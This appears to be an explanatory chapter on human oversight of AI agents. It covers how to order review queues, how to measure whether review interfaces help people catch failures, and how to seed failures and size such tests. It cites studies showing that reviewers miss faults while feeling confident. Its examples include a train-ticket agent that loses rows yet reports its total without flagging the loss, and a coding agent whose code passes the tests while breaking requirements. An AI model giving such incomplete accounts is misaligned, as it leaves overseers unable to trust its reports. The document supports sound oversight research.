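Suppose these items reach a person who is free at 9:00:

| Arrives | Item | Time needed |
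|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A draft report is ready for review | 15 minutes |
| 9:02 | An agent asks to delete an old customer table | 5 minutes |
| 9:03 | An agent asks which color a chart should be | 1 minute |
| 9:04 | An agent is emailing customers the wrong invoice | 2 minutes |

The order determines when the person stops the emails:

| Queue | Reaches the emails at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
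| By arrival | 9:21 | Trivial requests delay urgent ones |
| By stakes and reversibility | 9:04 | Interrupts the report review |
| In hourly batches | 10:00 | Urgent items wait for the next batch |
| By exception | 9:04, if software detects the problem | Undetected problems never appear |

Stakes and urgency need separate labels. Deleting a customer table is serious, but if the agent waits for approval, the person has time to read the request carefully. Emails that are going out every minute are more urgent, because they can't be unsent. A queue sorted only by seriousness could put the deletion first.

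Batched review suits related work that can wait. If an agent finishes a group of changes before asking for review, the person can see how they fit together and switch tasks less often. A batch of 40 approvals with one "approve all" button would bring back approval fatigue, so the software should group related actions, not just those that arrived in the same hour.

Researchers have tested parts of these designs, mostly outside AI. In laboratory work on interruptions, people generally did best when they could choose when to deal with each interruption, but immediate interruption was better when small delays mattered. This supports letting the report review continue when the chart question arrives but interrupting it for the emails. In the drone simulation, management by exception still lost capacity because operators didn't always realize a drone needed attention.

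There is less evidence for AI agents. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing system described earlier, uses reversibility to decide which actions need approval, but its user studies didn't compare ways to order a queue of requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose batch review and extra checks before consequential actions, but tested neither. To compare queues fairly, researchers would give people the same agents and planted problems with each queue, then count both the problems people stopped in time and the requests they cleared.

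However a queue is ordered, it contains only what an agent or a monitoring program has raised. The train-ticket agent that lost 12 rows would have reported its total without raising a request. Someone who supervises by exception therefore needs to set aside time to check a random sample of the runs that raised no request, and to subtract that time before working out how many agents they can supervise.

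## How can one tell whether an interface improves oversight?

A reviewer can work faster with a new interface and feel more confident in each verdict, yet catch fewer failures. Whether a test reveals this depends on what it measures, what it compares the interface with, and how many failures the test includes.

### What to measure

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 runs with a plain list and another 1,000 with a new interface that puts an AI summary above each run. Each set contains 20 failures. These results are invented:

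| Measure | Plain list | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| False alarms, out of 980 sound runs | 49 | 20 |
| Confidence in correct verdicts (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Failures caught, out of 20 | 14 | 10 |

The new interface does better on the first three measures. Overall accuracy also rises, from 94.5% to 97%, even though reviewers miss four more failures, because nearly all the runs are sound. Sensitivity barely changes (d′ falls from 2.17 to 2.05), so the summaries have mainly made reviewers more reluctant to flag runs.

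Counting only the errors reviewers catch is no better, because it rewards them for being too suspicious, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out. The paper proposes including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. For agent runs, the equivalent could be sound runs that look odd, such as one where the agent deletes a folder because the user asked it to.

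An evaluation should report reviewers' average confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts. If reviewers miss a failure but are very confident in their verdict, nobody will look at that run again. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Magentic-UI's redesigned display made reviewers very confident in such wrong verdicts.

A reviewer can also flag a faulty run for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, therefore records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the requirement that the answer violated. In a stricter test, the reviewer would correct the fault and the experimenters would check the correction.

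Human effort can also be measured as an outcome. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The amount of review needed to reach a given reliability could also be used to compare two interfaces for one system.

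### Preference, understanding and proxy tasks

Asking people which interface they prefer is much easier than measuring what they miss, but they may prefer the worse interface. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

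In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, which was a *proxy task* (an easier task that stands in for the real one). In the other, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them could see the AI's answers and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
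| Accuracy when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with an ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

The proxy task showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations. When people judged the meals themselves, most of them preferred the explanation that left them worse at resisting the AI's mistakes. They also rated their understanding of the AI about the same with both explanations, so a questionnaire on understanding would not have revealed the 15-point gap.

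Judging meals is very different from reviewing agent runs, but tests of review tools have similar weaknesses. People rated GROVE's merged graph better for understanding a set of outputs even in experiments where they answered more questions correctly with a list. The benefits reported for Atlas were all self-rated. In Hodoscope's ranking test, a failure counted as found before any person had read it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes much of the empirical research on AI oversight as controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial tasks.

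Asking participants to think aloud can also distort a test. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through their decisions about the meals, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. Think-aloud sessions can show why an interface confuses people, but the hit rate should come from a separate group who work without talking.

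### Checking without finding the fault

A busy reviewer may be checking the wrong things, so logs of clicks, tests and reading time can mislead even though they look more objective than ratings. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

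There were 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more attempts fixed the defect in other ways, for a total of 28. An activity log would have shown extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts, though most of those 65 failed. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

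In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface might help there by listing the requirements that no test has covered, but they didn't evaluate the idea. Four of the six tasks contained a silent or an obvious defect, so the rarity of defects doesn't explain the misses.

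### Does the person improve on the AI?

When an interface includes an AI judge, a test should also measure the judge alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this as showing that teams do worse than either people or AI alone, but the teams did better on average than people alone.

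The second comparison depended on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | g, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People better alone | 0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Creating content | 0.19 |
| Choosing among options | −0.27 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Deciding whether a run is faulty is the kind of task in the last row.

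In one of the studies, which used the same design for several tasks, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at telling when to overrule the AI. Showing the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

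The gap has persisted with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect, so teams might have been catching up. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found much the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

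Teams of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments might explain this. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

These averages cover very different tasks, so we can't use them to predict how well a particular review tool will work. An organization may also need a person to make the decision, for legal or safety reasons. In that case, an interface is worthwhile if reviewers do better with it than without it.

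Researchers can measure what reviewers add by adapting a method from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which separates problems the AI can solve alone from those it can't. In a review test, they would separate failures the AI judge flagged from those it missed. If an interface helps reviewers catch more of the flagged failures, they may simply be accepting the judge's verdicts, whereas catching more of the missed ones requires them to find something the judge didn't. Researchers could also test whether to show reviewers the judge's verdict at all, since *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

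### Designing the test

A sound test plants failures in a set of runs, then compares the new interface with a plain list of the same runs. The list should have the full text and a search box, because almost any tool would beat a bad baseline.

The planted failures should be of several kinds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. People may have different weaknesses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI and caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. A single hit rate would hide such differences, so researchers should score each kind of failure separately.

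The test should include at least one kind of fault that the reviewers' instructions don't mention. A checklist could help reviewers find the faults it lists but distract them from others, and a test with only listed faults would measure only the benefit. If reviewers learn afterwards what they missed, this part of the test works only once per reviewer.

Airport screening provides evidence that seeds measure a real skill. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 baggage screeners over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes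 than of the real items, so seeds are better for comparing interfaces than for estimating how many real failures reviewers catch.

Editing a finished transcript can leave later steps that no longer match the edited one. A more natural way to seed the train-ticket fault would be to make the file load only 400 of its 412 rows and then let the agent run.

Seeds also need realistic spacing. In the Python study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a test that places seeds close together could make reviewers look more alert than they would be in ordinary work, where perhaps 1% of runs are faulty. Sessions should also last well beyond half an hour, so the vigilance decrement has time to appear.

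Reviewers should get the same total time with each interface, so that they can cover more runs with a faster one. In the invented example, 500 hours is enough for 1,000 runs with the list and 1,200 with the new interface. Reviewers would catch 14 of 20 failures with the list and 12 of 24 with the new interface. If the new interface took only 20 minutes per run, they would read 1,500 runs and catch 15 of 30 failures, so it would be slightly better than the list wherever there are always more runs to read.

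### How many failures the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of failures with the list, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% *power*). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this formula for the number of cases in each group:

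n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75, and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. This gives

n = [1.96 × 0.662 + 0.842 × 0.654]² / 0.15² ≈ 152.

The test therefore needs about 150 failures per interface, which means about 15,000 runs per interface if 1% of runs fail. At two and a half hours per run, that would take one person about 18 years of full-time work. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many runs.

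Published studies are far smaller. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) found that the most common sample size in papers at CHI 2014, a major conference on human-computer interaction, was 12. The final Magentic-UI study also had 12 participants, who judged 24 wrong answers with each display. By the same formula, 24 independent cases per display give only about a 19% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detection, the hit rate would have to rise to about 93%.

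Even 152 may be too few, because the formula assumes independent cases. Suppose each reviewer uses one interface and judges ten failures, and verdicts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The survey correction used earlier for repeated runs then multiplies 152 by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 290.

The choice of seeds also matters. In the Python study, the share of silent defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the results of a test with few seeds may reflect those seeds more than the interface. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that the usual power calculations ignore this variation between test items. Researchers therefore need many different seeds as well as many reviewers. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people increases power more than adding cases for each person.

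### What cheaper tests give up

Raising the share of test runs that contain failures reduces the reading most. At a prevalence of 10%, 152 failures require 1,520 runs per interface. Reading a ten-minute excerpt of each run instead of the whole run would take about 250 hours, or one working day for each of 32 people. But reviewers will expect failures and probably catch more of them than they would in ordinary work. Excerpts also leave out contradictions between distant parts of a run, which some interfaces are designed to reveal.

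A test needs fewer reviewers if each one uses both interfaces, and differences between reviewers affect the result less. But people learn as they go. In the Python study, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. That 23-point gain is larger than the 15-point difference the test is meant to detect, so half of the reviewers should start with each interface.

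A team can also seed failures in its everyday work and collect results over months, as airports do. This keeps failures rare and sessions realistic, but makes false alarms hard to count. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because many of the bags screeners rejected broke other rules. Similarly, a reviewer who flags an unseeded run may have found a real failure, so someone has to check each flagged run.

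Reviewers may also learn to recognize old seeds. At the airport, the average hit rate rose to around 90%, perhaps because screeners had become more skilled or because the images had become familiar. The scores then distinguished less well between screeners. An acceptably reliable score required about 93 fakes per screener in the first half-year, but 189 in the last half-year. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

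AI reviewers can stand in for people at much lower cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used one to check financial briefs with seeded errors, but cautions that the test provides no direct evidence about people. AI reviewers can help find seeded errors that are too obvious or don't work, but they could rank two interfaces wrongly if they overlook omissions that people would catch.

A team with the resources for only a small test can still run one if it reports the test's power along with the result. Hickey and colleagues note that other researchers can later combine small studies in a meta-analysis. To combine interface tests, they would need the hits and false alarms for each kind of seed, because a test on 24 failures could find "no significant difference" even if the interface caused a large improvement or a large loss.
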